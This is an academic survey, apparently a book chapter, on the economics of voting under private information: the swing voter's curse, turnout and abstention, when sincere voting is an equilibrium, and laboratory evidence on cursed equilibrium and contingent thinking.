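John Matsusaka suggested another explanation in 1995. In his theory, people get more satisfaction from voting the surer they are of their choice, so the badly informed are the first to abstain. Both this theory and the swing voter's curse predict that information raises turnout. Good evidence for this comes from Copenhagen, where officials tried out a reform in four of the city's fifteen districts before holding a referendum on it. David Lassen found that residents of those districts were more likely to vote. That is better evidence than the usual correlation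 between knowledge and voting, which could arise because people who intend to vote inform themselves first. But it doesn't show which theory is right, because they differ only on whether an uninformed person should also respond to partisans and to other voters' knowledge, which Matsusaka's voters ignore.

### The curse in the laboratory

Battaglini and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They put Princeton students into groups of seven and had each group vote on which of two jars the experimenter had chosen. One jar held six white balls and two red, the other six white and two yellow. Each student privately drew a ball, so she learned the answer with probability one-quarter and otherwise learned nothing. She could vote for either jar or abstain. Every member received 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds a computer acted as a partisan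 by adding two or four votes for jar 1. In half the sessions the jars were equally likely to be chosen, and in the others jar 1 had a probability of five-ninths.

The students made 1,680 decisions. All 422 informed decisions were correct. The table shows what the uninformed students did. In equilibrium, none of them would vote for jar 1.

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Predicted votes for jar 2 | Votes for jar 2 | Votes for jar 1 | Abstentions |
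|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

Under Matsusaka's theory, uninformed students should abstain when the jars are equally likely and sometimes vote for jar 1 when it is more likely, however the computer votes. But the computer's votes made a large difference. In the last row, 58 per cent of uninformed students voted for the jar they had reason to think less likely, and 4 per cent voted for the other. When there were no partisans to offset, uninformed students usually abstained, even when the prior favoured jar 1.

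Matsusaka's theory fits best in the fourth row, where a fifth of the uninformed students voted for jar 1. Most of those votes came from one of the two sessions, where 30 per cent did so, compared with 10 per cent in the other. The students also fell short of the prediction in the last row. They may not have worked out what a tie would imply, because a student who simply tried to cancel the computer's votes would behave in much the same way.

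### Letting the experts decide

Nobody in that experiment knew how many other members of the group were informed. Colleagues on a standing committee usually know who the experts are, and the experts can be wrong. Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, put 141 people in Copenhagen into groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, everyone received a signal about which of two boxes held a prize and knew how reliable each member's signal was.

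With one expert and two non-experts, there are two equilibria. In the first, everybody votes, and a non-expert is pivotal only when the other two disagree. They are equally likely to disagree whichever box is correct, so their disagreement is not evidence for either box, and she should follow her own signal. In the second, both non-experts abstain. If one of them voted, she would be pivotal only when she contradicted the expert, and the expert is more likely to be right. Which equilibrium is better for the group depends on how much more accurate the expert is than the non-experts.

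| Group | Right if all vote | Right if non-experts abstain | Non-experts who abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert (90%), two non-experts (65%) | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| One expert (83%), two non-experts (79%) | 90% | 83% | 42% |
| Two experts (83%), one non-expert (79%) | 91% | 83% | 32% |

The percentages in the first column are the chances that a member's signal is right. When the expert's signal was much more accurate than the others', the non-experts nearly always abstained, which was best for the group. When it was only slightly more accurate, the non-experts still abstained 42 per cent of the time, although the group would have done better if everybody had voted.

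The last row is harder to reconcile with equilibrium. If both experts vote, the non-expert is pivotal only when they disagree, and her signal is then right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. She should vote, but 32 per cent of non-experts abstained while the experts almost always voted. Morton and Tyran conclude that people follow a norm of leaving decisions to experts, even when doing so is a mistake.

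In further rounds, all three members had equally good signals. Only 7 per cent of people abstained when the signals were right 65 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when they were right 79 per cent of the time. People with a 65 per cent signal nearly always voted when the other members' signals were equally good, but nearly always abstained when another member was a strong expert. Their own confidence cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. Both a norm of deference and the swing voter's curse can explain it, but only the norm also explains the third group in the table.

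### What other voters know

If people defer in real elections as they did in Copenhagen, a person should be less likely to vote when those around her are well informed. McMurray (2010), in *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention*, tested this with the American National Election Studies, which interview citizens before and after elections. He ranked respondents against others in the same state and year by education, age, income and political knowledge. People who ranked higher were more likely to vote, and once the analysis allowed for rank, their absolute level of information made no significant difference. The same held for voting in races for governor or senator among people who had voted for president.

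McMurray's *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* (2025) extends the analysis to the nineteen presidential elections from 1948 to 2020. Interviewers rated how well informed each respondent seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. A person rated one level higher was about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. If 10 per cent of the voters in her state moved from low to high levels of information, she was 2.5 to 3.4 points less likely to vote. Extrapolated to all the voters in the state, the effect is 25 to 34 points, about the same as lowering her own rating by two levels.

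The pattern for roll-off was similar. Among people who had voted for president, moving 10 per cent of a person's fellow voters from low to high information made her about 1.6 percentage points less likely to also vote for Congress. The estimates had the expected signs when McMurray measured information by education or age, but not when he measured it by income. The income result is some reassurance that the other results do not simply reflect differences between rich and poor states.

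Neither Matsusaka's theory nor a sense of civic duty explains why other people's knowledge would affect whether someone votes. Still, the evidence is a correlation, and the comparisons account only for lasting differences between states and for differences between years that affect all states. A campaign that concentrated on the best-informed residents of each state could produce the same ranking effect without anyone deferring to better-informed voters. Turnout was also self-reported, and some respondents who said they had voted had not.

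Comparing general elections with party primaries tests the motive more directly. People in the same party presumably agree more about goals, so if voters defer only to those who share their goals, other voters' knowledge should matter more in a primary. McMurray found effects of about the same size in both. He takes this as a sign that people believe even their political opponents have goals like their own. But one would also expect similar effects if the correlation had a cause unrelated to trust.

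## Juries in which sincere voting returns

When seven or more residents of Ann's street had to vote, those who had seen a near miss did better by voting to keep the street open. A tie among the other voters was stronger evidence for state B, in which keeping it open is safer, than a near miss was for state A, in which closing it is safer. Sincere voting can be a best response again if residents may abstain, if they are unsure why others vote as they do, or if their votes can spare everyone a recount.

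### Staying at home instead of switching

In Krishna and Morgan's model, residents may abstain, and each has a private cost of voting that is independent of her signal. Everyone still wants the safer option, and the number of residents follows a Poisson distribution.

Suppose residents who saw a near miss turned out at the same rate as those who had a quiet hour. Close results would then be more likely in state B, as they were under compulsory voting. A vote would therefore be worth more to residents who had a quiet hour, since their signal favours B, and they would go to more trouble to cast it. In equilibrium, they turn out at a higher rate, so a tie now implies that more residents saw a near miss than had a quiet hour.

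In Krishna and Morgan's numerical example, the electorate averages 100 people. A near miss has probability 3/4 in state A, and a quiet hour has probability 2/3 in state B. In equilibrium, turnout is 15.2 per cent among residents who saw a near miss and 18.1 per cent among those who saw a quiet hour. If everyone voted, one vote would be about 2,000 times as likely to matter in state B as in state A. At an equal turnout of 17 per cent, it would still be 3.3 times as likely to matter in state B, enough to outweigh the evidence from a near miss. At the equilibrium rates, the probability of state B when a vote matters is only 50.4 per cent, so each resident should vote according to her own signal.

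### Why people who turn out vote sincerely

Apart from ties, a vote to close the street matters when closing is one vote behind, and a vote to keep it open matters when closing is one vote ahead. Closing is more likely to be ahead in state A, so the results in which a vote to keep the street open matters are stronger evidence for state A than those in which a vote to close it matters.

Suppose Ann has seen a near miss and is willing to give up an evening to vote for closing the street. She must expect her vote to do some good, so state A must be the more likely state when her vote matters. State A is then even more likely when a vote to keep the street open would matter, so that vote would do harm. The same argument with the options swapped shows that a resident who has seen a quiet hour should not vote to close the street.

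The table gives the odds that each ballot would help rather than harm when it matters, calculated from the turnout rates in the example.

| Signal | Vote to close | Vote to keep open |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.4 to 1 in favour | 3.4 to 1 against |
| Quiet hour | 4.2 to 1 against | 1.8 to 1 in favour |

This argument requires that people can abstain without losing anything. A fine for not voting can get someone to vote even though her vote does harm on average, and she may then do less harm by voting against her signal. A sense of duty that outweighs the trouble of voting has the same effect. If most people vote in national elections out of duty, Krishna and Morgan's argument does not show that they should vote sincerely.

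### Large electorates with voluntary voting

As with private preferences, the turnout rate tends to zero as the electorate grows, while the number of voters with each signal grows without limit, whatever the distribution of costs. Krishna and Morgan prove that the better option then wins with a probability that tends to one. They also prove that every equilibrium is sincere, and that a large electorate has only one. If $r$ is the probability of a near miss in state A and $s$ the probability of a quiet hour in state B, the turnout rates $p_a$ after a near miss and $p_b$ after a quiet hour approach the ratio

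$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} \to \left(\frac{\sqrt{1-r}+\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{1-s}}\right)^2$$

At this ratio, close results become rare at the same rate in both states. On Ann's street, where the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.60, the ratio is 0.72, and the better option gets about 68 per cent of the vote in either state.

If voting is free, everyone who saw a quiet hour votes, and so do about 72 per cent of those who saw a near miss. Krishna and Morgan show that no planner could improve on this. Even if people always voted sincerely, compulsory voting would be worse in their example once the average electorate reached 11. An extra vote from someone who saw a near miss changes the result only when the count is close, which happens more often in state B, where her vote is a mistake.

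They also argue that the model can produce realistic turnout. In an electorate of 400,000, about the size of an American congressional district, they find a distribution of voting costs that gives turnout of 40 per cent among citizens who receive one signal and 50 per cent among those who receive the other. But this requires half of all citizens to have a voting cost below about 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ times the value of the right decision. Like the private-preference models of turnout, this one is more convincing for small electorates, such as a residents' association.

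### Three voting systems in the laboratory

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested these predictions with 216 students in Pittsburgh. In each of 20 rounds, a computer put the students into new groups of nine and assigned each group a red or a blue jar with equal probability. Nine of the ten balls in the red jar were red, and six of the ten in the blue jar were blue. Each student privately drew one ball and voted on which jar the group had. Each group member earned 100 points, worth a dollar, if the majority was right, 50 if the vote tied and nothing if it was wrong.

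A red ball was the weaker signal, because four of the balls in the blue jar were also red. In some sessions everyone had to vote, and in others students could choose "no choice" instead. In a third set of sessions, students who chose "no choice" also received a bonus of 0 to 10 points, which varied from person to person, so voting meant giving up the bonus.

| | Compulsory | Voluntary, free | Voluntary, costly |
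|---|---|---|---|
| Red-ball voters who chose blue: predicted | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Red-ball voters who chose blue: observed | 10.4% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Blue-ball voters who chose red: observed | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Turnout with a red ball: predicted | – | 54% | 27% |
| Turnout with a red ball: observed | – | 71% | 41% |
| Turnout with a blue ball: predicted | – | 100% | 55% |
| Turnout with a blue ball: observed | – | 94% | 70% |
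| Groups right: predicted | 90.3% | 93.1% | 85.4% |
| Groups right: observed | 85.6% | 89.7% | 84.4% |

Students with a red ball voted against it about twice as often when they had to vote as when voting was voluntary. There were only four sessions of each system. The difference from costly voluntary voting is fairly clear (p = 0.011), while the difference from free voluntary voting is weaker (p = 0.075) but grows stronger in the last ten rounds. Students with a blue ball always turned out more than those with a red one. Groups were right more often under some systems than others, in the predicted order, but the differences were small and, over all 20 rounds, not statistically significant.

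Turnout was higher than predicted except among blue-ball holders when voting was free, all of whom were predicted to vote. In the costly sessions, people abstained more often when the bonus was larger, but without the sharp cutoffs in the theory. Estimated cutoffs were 3.3 points for a red ball and 8.4 for a blue one, compared with predictions of 2.7 and 5.5. Turnout moved towards the predictions with experience. Among red-ball holders in the costly sessions, for example, it fell from 44 per cent in the first ten rounds to 38 per cent in the last ten.

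The extra turnout affects how to interpret the sincere votes. If everyone in the free voluntary sessions had behaved at the average rates, a student with a red ball would have earned about two points more by abstaining than by voting red, yet most students with a red ball voted red. Under compulsory voting, by a similar calculation, she would have earned about 3.5 points more by voting blue than by voting red, because too few others had switched. The lack of switching also made errors lopsided, as groups forced to vote were right 99 per cent of the time with the red jar but only 73 per cent with the blue one, compared with the predicted 96 and 85 per cent.

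When voting is voluntary and costless and the group has a fixed odd number of members, there is a second equilibrium in which everyone votes. Each vote then matters only when the others are tied, so the compulsory equilibrium, in which 15.6 per cent of red-ball votes are insincere, is still an equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan avoid this by making the number of people random, and a cost of voting also removes it in the experiment. The students' behaviour was closer to the sincere equilibrium, in which nobody votes against a signal, although their turnout was between the levels in the two equilibria.

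### Not knowing why others vote as they do

The jury model assumes that voters know exactly how ballots depend on the evidence, so when Ann imagines a tie, she can only revise her view of the state. If she is also unsure who the other voters are, she may learn more about them than about the state from a tie. Avidit Acharya and Adam Meirowitz develop this idea in a 2014 draft of *Sincere voting in large elections*, using a model in which everyone must vote but an unknown number of people do not care which option wins.

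Suppose 1,001 people vote in Ann's town. There is a 99 per cent chance that they all care about safety and a 1 per cent chance that 80 per cent of them are indifferent. Those who care vote according to their signals, and each indifferent person votes to close the street with probability 0.481. If everyone cares, the expected vote for closing is 75 per cent in state A and 40 per cent in state B. If 80 per cent are indifferent, it is 53.5 per cent in state A and 46.5 per cent in state B.

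A tie is then about 60 million times as likely when most people are indifferent as when everyone cares and the state is B. If Ann learned of a tie, she would be almost certain that she was in the unusual case where most people are indifferent. In that case a tie is equally likely in the two states, so it gives her no evidence about safety. A near miss still makes the odds on state A 1.875 to 1, so she should vote to close the street.

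The 0.481 figure comes from what Acharya and Meirowitz call calibration. If indifferent people voted to close the street less often, so that the expected vote for closing was exactly half in state A, a tie in a large electorate would be overwhelming evidence for A. If they voted to close it more often, so that the expected vote was half in state B, a tie would be overwhelming evidence for B. The evidence from a tie changes continuously between these extremes, so at some probability of voting to close, a tie is neutral. If the prior favours one state, a different probability makes a tie offset the prior exactly. In either case, a small amount of evidence is enough to decide how someone votes.

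The draft proves that a sincere equilibrium is *generic* in large electorates. Any jury model of the usual kind, including the one in which Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting fails, can be changed slightly so that it has a sincere equilibrium that survives further small changes. The chance that most people are indifferent can be tiny but not zero, and the smaller it is, the larger the electorate must be. In the example, it takes about 260 other voters before most of the ties in state B come from the unusual case, so the result is of no use for a jury of twelve.

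A bigger problem is that indifferent people have no reason to vote to close the street with probability 0.481. With 1,001 voters, sincere voting is a best response only if that probability is between about 0.477 and 0.484. With 100,001 voters, the range is a hundred times narrower.

The 2017 article of the same name largely removes this problem by replacing the indifferent people with voters who receive no evidence. If these voters also want the better option, their own reasoning can lead them to provide the balance. When a tie would be evidence for state A, they all prefer to vote to close the street, which makes ties more likely in state B. They are willing to split their votes only when a tie leaves the two states about equally likely, and then a voter with a signal should follow it.

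The conclusion is also stronger than the draft's. In a large enough electorate, voters with either signal vote sincerely in *every* nondegenerate equilibrium in which people of the same type vote alike, whereas the draft showed only that an equilibrium with sincere voting exists. "Nondegenerate" excludes equilibria in which all types vote for the same alternative, according to a University of Utah summary of the research. The expected number of voters without evidence can be as small as one likes, but voters must still be unsure how common such voters are.

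Both versions require people to be sure what their signals mean. In the draft, a near miss may be weak or strong evidence, but everyone knows that on a safe street, near misses are never more common than quiet hours. If people doubted even this, ties could arise in more ways, and Acharya and Meirowitz note that their proof would break down.

### Avoiding a recount

A voter may also care about something other than who wins. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in another paper called *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, study an election in which a moderately close count triggers a recount that costs every voter something. The recount never changes the totals, so its only effect is the cost.

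Suppose 1,001 people vote as their signals point. Closing the street wins outright with more than 70.5 per cent of the vote, and keeping it open wins outright if closing gets less than 45 per cent. Any share in between leads to a recount, after which a simple majority decides. A vote can now matter when closing's share is at 45, 50 or 70.5 per cent.

In state A, closing is expected to get 75 per cent of the vote, so 70.5 per cent is by far the most likely of the three margins. Closing wins at that margin anyway, but one more vote for it would avoid the recount. In state B, closing is expected to get 40 per cent, so the most likely margin is 45 per cent, where one more vote to keep the street open would avoid the recount. A tie in state B is about four million times less likely than a result at the 45 per cent margin, so even a small recount cost outweighs the value of deciding the winner.

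Ann should therefore vote to close the street if she thinks state A is more likely, and to keep it open if she thinks state B is more likely. She can rely on her signal alone because the two thresholds make a vote about equally likely to matter in each state. Recounts are rare, occurring in about six of every 10,000 elections.

The thresholds have to be set precisely. If closing needed 70 per cent instead of 70.5 to win outright, a vote would be about three times as likely to matter in state B as in state A, and people who saw a near miss should switch. Rules that order recounts only for near-ties, such as results between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, would not help, because those results are far more likely in state B. The method also fails if the prior strongly favours one state, or if so many uninformed voters split their votes unpredictably that the expected shares in the two states overlap.

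Damiano, Li and Suen show that less carefully chosen thresholds can still lead to the option the majority would want if it knew the state. If each threshold lies between the expected vote shares for closing in the two states, some equilibrium elects that option with a probability that tends to one. In that equilibrium, all voters with one signal follow it, but only some of those with the other signal do.

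Their model also includes a minority who want the opposite of what the majority wants in each state. They too vote according to their signals, because in a large electorate they can hardly affect the winner but still want to avoid a recount. The paper calls this sincere voting, but for the minority it is only informative voting. For example, a minority voter who sees a near miss would keep the street open if she decided alone, because she wants the more dangerous arrangement, yet she votes to close it.

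### Electorates with mixed aims

In *Sincere voting in an electorate with heterogeneous preferences*, Ginzburg (2017) notes that there is little empirical support for the insincere voting that the theory predicts. He shows that if voters disagree enough, nearly all of them can vote sincerely in equilibrium.

A simple calculation suggests why division among residents can make sincere voting a best response. Suppose a tie would halve the odds on state A. For a resident who saw a near miss, confidence in closing the street would fall from 65 per cent to 48 per cent. This changes her vote only if the confidence she requires lies between those figures. If most people would close the street on much weaker evidence, or refuse even on much stronger evidence, then for most of them the sincere vote is also the best response.

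Whether sincere votes lead to a good result is a separate question. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) studies voters who decide whether to accept a restrictive policy during a pandemic. Some always want it, some never do, and the rest are *contingent*, meaning they want it only if the risk is high. The aim is to reach the *informed majority decision*, the one the electorate would make if everyone knew the risk.

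Suppose 20 per cent of voters always accept, 30 per cent always reject, 50 per cent are contingent, and the policy needs 60 per cent of the vote. If contingent voters follow signals that are right 75 per cent of the time when the risk is high, the policy gets 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.75, or 57.5 per cent, and fails when it should pass. If the signals are instead right 90 per cent of the time, it gets 65 per cent and passes. With the 75 per cent signals, contingent voters can still get the right result by accepting with probability 0.96 after a high signal and 0.48 after a low one, which gives the policy 62 per cent when the risk is high and about 49 per cent when it is low.

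When everyone is contingent, following signals works in a large electorate exactly when the threshold lies between the shares of people who receive a high signal in the two states. Sincere voting can fail even then, because sincere voters may ignore their signals. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, signals are right 80 per cent of the time and the two states are equally likely. Accepting the policy is worth 5 if the risk is high and 1 if it is low, while rejecting it is worth 0 and 2. After a low signal, accepting is worth 1.8 on average and rejecting 1.6, so even people with low signals sincerely vote to accept. The policy always passes, and people receive 3 on average. A large electorate that followed its signals under majority rule would almost always choose correctly, and people would receive about 3.5.

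The sincere vote is unanimous, so no single voter can change the outcome. Han and colleagues therefore use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no *group* of voters can gain appreciably by changing their votes together. They prove that, in large electorates, sincere voting reaches the informed majority decision if and only if it is an equilibrium in this sense. The same holds for other ways of voting, as long as voters with fixed preferences vote for what they want.

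This result depends heavily on the stricter definition, which requires that contingent voters who are getting a bad outcome be able to agree on a better plan, such as the probabilities of 0.96 and 0.48. Under the usual definition, bad equilibria such as the unanimous vote to accept remain.

### A poll before the vote

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* that agreeing on such a plan is hard. Suppose everyone is contingent, and more than half receive a high signal even when the risk is low. The paper shows that a single majority vote then has no equilibrium of the kind it studies in which everyone with the same signal is certain to cast the same ballot. Voters must either randomise or somehow decide which of them will ignore their signals.

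One proposal adds a non-binding first round, after which voters see the count and vote again. Contingent voters follow their signals in the first round, then vote sincerely in the second, given their own signals and the count. These strategies form an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the electorate grows. Being pivotal in the final round adds little to what voters already know from the first count, as after a jury's straw vote.

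In an example with 20 voters, 5 always accept, 6 always reject and 9 are contingent. The risk is high with probability 0.6. Each person receives a high signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. The five who always accept vote that way in the poll, so 11 poll votes to accept mean that six of the nine contingent voters received high signals. Six is the fewest that makes high risk more likely than low risk, and all nine then vote to accept. If the poll has fewer than 11 votes to accept, all nine vote to reject.

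This rule gives the right result only about 76 per cent of the time, so the near-certainty result applies to much larger electorates. The rule also requires contingent voters to know how many committed supporters there are. They expect 12.2 votes in the poll if the risk is high and 10.4 if it is low, so misjudging the number of supporters by two would completely hide the difference. They need less precision in a large electorate, because any cutoff clearly between the two expected counts works. Han and colleagues also simulated the elections with AI agents as voters. When the signals were biased towards one option, agents that used a reasoning model reached the informed majority decision more often with two rounds than with one.

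Voters can ignore the poll, so every equilibrium of the single vote, including those with randomised ballots, is still an equilibrium when a poll is held first. The coalition-proof definition again rules out the bad ones, because the contingent voters could do better by sharing their signals in the poll and then voting together.

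## Whether people reason from being pivotal

To find her best vote on the street with seven voters, Ann had to form a belief about how the others would vote, notice that her ballot mattered only if they split three to three, and work out that such a split was evidence for state B. A voter can go wrong at any of these steps.

Most voting experiments test all the steps together. Laboratory jurors who voted to convict against their own signals may have reasoned through every step, or they may have disliked being the one who set the defendant free. Those who followed their signals may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from odd beliefs about the others. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, removed much of this ambiguity by replacing the other voters with computers.

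### One voter and two computers

A jar holds ten balls, some red and the rest blue, and a computer draws one. Two computerised voters see its colour. If it is red, both vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with probability $q$ and Red otherwise, independently of the other. The subject knows this rule and the number of red balls, but sees neither the drawn ball nor the computers' votes. She votes Red or Blue and earns 2 dollars if the majority vote matches the ball's colour.

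The subject should always vote Blue, because her vote changes the outcome only when the two computers split, and they can split only if the ball is blue. If the ball is red, both computers vote Red and she wins however she votes. Suppose seven of the ten balls are red and $q$ is one half, so that each computer is equally likely to vote Red or Blue when the ball is blue. Voting Blue then wins 92.5 per cent of the time and voting Red wins 77.5 per cent, even though Red is the sincere vote because the ball is more likely to be red.

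The subject is told the rule that the other voters follow, so she doesn't have to guess how they vote. She doesn't have to calculate any probabilities either, because a split among the other votes proves that the ball is blue. She only has to think of that case. She can also find the answer by comparing her two possible votes for each colour of ball, and Esponda and Vespa count both methods as strategic.

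These details come from a 2012 draft of Esponda and Vespa's *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*. Students played 45 rounds in which the jars and the value of $q$ varied. The two colours swapped roles in some rounds, so always voting Blue did not work. A student counted as strategic from the point where she voted correctly in every remaining round. Sixty students learned nothing about their results until the end, while 58 saw the ball, the votes and their payoff after each round.

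The students then received two hints, both questions. The first was how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers split, and the second was whether a subject's vote could change the majority if the ball was red. Finally, the students read an explanation of why Blue was the right vote.

| Stage | Strategic without feedback | Strategic with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| By round 40 | 19% | 47% |
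| When also writing advice for another student | 22% | 50% |
| After both hints | 28% | 52% |
| After the explanation | 57% | 62% |

When the hints began, 76 of the 118 students were not voting strategically. Half of them answered the first question correctly, so they knew what a split implied, but only one of these voted correctly in the next four rounds. Of the 76 who were still not strategic at the second question, 62 knew that they could not change the result if the ball was red, and five of those switched to the correct vote. Many students knew the facts the argument needs but did not put them together. The explanation helped partly because students could copy its example. Three-quarters of the students voted correctly in the round that repeated the example, but many then voted incorrectly when the colours were swapped.

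Of the 79 students who were not strategic by round 40, 67 voted sincerely, voted for the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or mixed the two. With four red balls and $q$ at one quarter, each computer votes Red 85 per cent of the time, so a student who follows the computers votes Red even though the ball is probably blue. Her vote is insincere and responds to the other voters' strategies, but it is still a mistake. An insincere vote is therefore weak evidence that a voter has reasoned about being pivotal.

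### Seeing the votes first

Another 58 students faced the same problem but saw the computers' votes before casting their own. When they advised others how to vote after a split, 78 per cent gave the right advice in every case, compared with 22 per cent of the students who voted without seeing the computers' votes or getting feedback. Most of the students who saw a split could infer the colour of the ball from it.

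The students did not carry this skill over to splits they had to imagine. After 93 rounds, Esponda and Vespa asked them to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' choices, and only 21 per cent gave the right advice. Their main difficulty was therefore attending to the pivotal event, at least in a problem where the other steps were this easy.

### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, modelled a related mistake. Their players correctly predict how often other people take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. Let $\sigma(a \mid t)$ be the probability that the other voters cast the ballots $a$ when their private information is $t$. A voter whose own information is $t_k$ believes instead that this probability is

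$$\chi\,\bar\sigma(a \mid t_k) + (1-\chi)\,\sigma(a \mid t)$$

Here $\bar\sigma(a \mid t_k)$ is the average of $\sigma(a \mid t)$ over everything the others might know, weighted by how likely the voter thinks each possibility is. In a *cursed equilibrium*, everyone plays a best response to beliefs of this form. This is an ordinary Bayesian-Nash equilibrium when $\chi$ is 0, while voters are *fully cursed* when $\chi$ is 1 and see no connection between what others know and how those others vote.

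In a two-option vote with common values, the formula takes a simple form. Let $\pi$ be Ann's confidence in state A given her own signal, and $\pi_{\text{tie}}$ her confidence if she also used Bayes's rule to learn from a tie. A cursed voter who considers a tie puts the probability of state A at

$$(1-\chi)\,\pi_{\text{tie}} + \chi\,\pi$$

After a near miss, $\pi$ is 0.65. With seven sincere voters, $\pi_{\text{tie}}$ is 0.47, so Ann should vote to keep the street open. But if $\chi$ is above about 0.16, her confidence in state A stays above one half and she votes to close it. With 21 voters, a tie is much stronger evidence against state A, so she votes sincerely only if $\chi$ is above 0.70. Above 0.77, she votes sincerely in a group of any size.

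A fully cursed voter learns nothing from a tie and always votes sincerely, so a sincere vote can come from sound reasoning or from an error. For instance, when the students in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment voted sincerely in voluntary elections, they did what both equilibrium and full cursedness predict.

How much the error harms a group's decisions depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority, it makes a group of 21 residents only about two percentage points less likely to choose correctly than in equilibrium. Under unanimity, twelve fully cursed jurors with 70 per cent accurate signals convict a guilty defendant only 1.4 per cent of the time. Eyster and Rabin conclude that voting rules matter more when voters are cursed, because cursed voters do not adjust to a badly chosen threshold.

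The error does not affect equilibrium when preferences are private. Eyster and Rabin prove that if nobody can learn anything about her own payoffs from what others know, the cursed equilibria are the same as the Bayesian-Nash equilibria for every $\chi$. If Ann wants the street closed whatever others know, misunderstanding what a tie reveals does not change her vote.

People can also vote badly because they fail to imagine an event, even when the other voters have no relevant information. In another version of Esponda and Vespa's experiment, the computers voted without regard to the ball's colour, and a subject won if at least one of the three votes matched it. At least one computer always voted Red, so the subject always won when the ball was red, and only a vote for Blue could help. By round 40, 36 per cent of the 61 subjects were voting strategically. Cursedness cannot explain the other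 subjects' mistakes, because the computers had no private information to neglect. Sincere voting cannot hurt a voter in this way in an ordinary majority vote with private preferences, because it is weakly dominant there.

Eyster and Rabin's own evidence from voting is weak, though their evidence from auctions is much stronger. They reanalysed Guarnaschelli and colleagues' data on juries that needed a unanimous vote to convict. A $\chi$ of 0.32 fitted the juries of six, but no positive value fitted the juries of three.

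### Two routes to the same mistake

Cursed equilibrium in its original form does not explain why seeing the votes helps so much. Eyster and Rabin suggested that people may be less cursed about actions they have observed. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) builds this idea into a model whose players neglect information from hypothetical events but draw inferences from observed ones. This matches the gap between the two versions of the computer vote.

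People may instead understand how others' actions reflect their information, but not restrict their thinking to the cases in which their own choice matters. Such a voter knows that others' ballots carry evidence, yet votes as if her ballot alone decided the result. She also votes sincerely, although she is not cursed.

Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, separated the two errors with a game about a barrel of apples. A good barrel holds only good apples, and a bad barrel holds both good and bad ones. A computer and a subject each draw an apple privately and put it back. The computer accepts the barrel if its apple is good and rejects it otherwise, and the subject can get the barrel only if the computer rejects it. Since a rejection proves that the barrel is bad, the subject should always reject it too. The computer's rejection corresponds to a tie, because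 the subject's choice matters only then.

The 97 subjects played one version in which they could see the computer's choice and one in which they could not. After drawing a good apple, they correctly rejected the barrel 31 per cent of the time when the choice was hidden and 60 per cent when it was visible. About a third of the subjects did better when they could see the choice. The rest split evenly between those who reasoned correctly in both versions and those who followed their own apple in both.

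In some rounds, subjects could pay 10 points, a tenth of the prize, to see the computer's choice in advance. A person who connects the computer's choice with its apple only after seeing that choice would not expect to learn anything, so she would not pay. A person who understands the connection but cannot think through the cases would see some value in paying. Louis concludes from these decisions that the subjects who improved had understood the connection all along. The estimated share of each type depends on the method, though. When Louis fitted models of reasoning to all the data, the models classified a majority of subjects as cursed, and between a quarter and a third as understanding the connection but failing to think through the cases.

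Economists call it a failure of *contingent thinking* when people don't reason through each possible case before knowing which one is true. Overlooking a link between two things, such as a voter's evidence and her ballot, is a form of *correlation neglect*. Showing people the votes should help with contingent thinking, but it does little for someone who doesn't realize that votes reflect evidence.

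Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested whether people can think about a tie when someone describes it to them. Each subject voted with two computers on the colour of a ball from a jar of seven white balls and three black ones. If the ball was white, both computers voted White, and if it was black, one voted White and the other Black. Some subjects simply voted. Others learned that they would receive 5 dollars if the ball was white, and chose a vote to apply if it was black and the computers had split. Neither group knew the colour of the ball, but the second group voted for the wrong colour about half as often.

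In an additional treatment, Esponda and Vespa pointed out to subjects when their vote mattered but did not ask them to choose for that case. This did not reduce mistakes by a statistically significant amount. People seem to need to put themselves in that situation as well as know that it is the only one that counts. The table shows which steps subjects in each design had to work out for themselves.

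| Design | Belief about others' strategies | Attention to the pivotal event | Update on that event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury experiments with human voters | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Computer voters, votes hidden | Announced | Needed | Needed, but simple |
| Computer voters, votes visible | Announced | Supplied | Needed, but simple |
| Computer voters, choice for the split only | Announced | Supplied | Supplied |

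The last step may be harder than it is in these designs, where the update is simple. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, compared how people update on evidence they have seen and on evidence they might see. In another version of the paper, they report that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative, and that asymmetric signals make it harder to compare the possible cases. Ann's signals are asymmetric, and she has to learn from a hypothetical tie, so she could think of the tie and still underestimate how strongly it favours state B.

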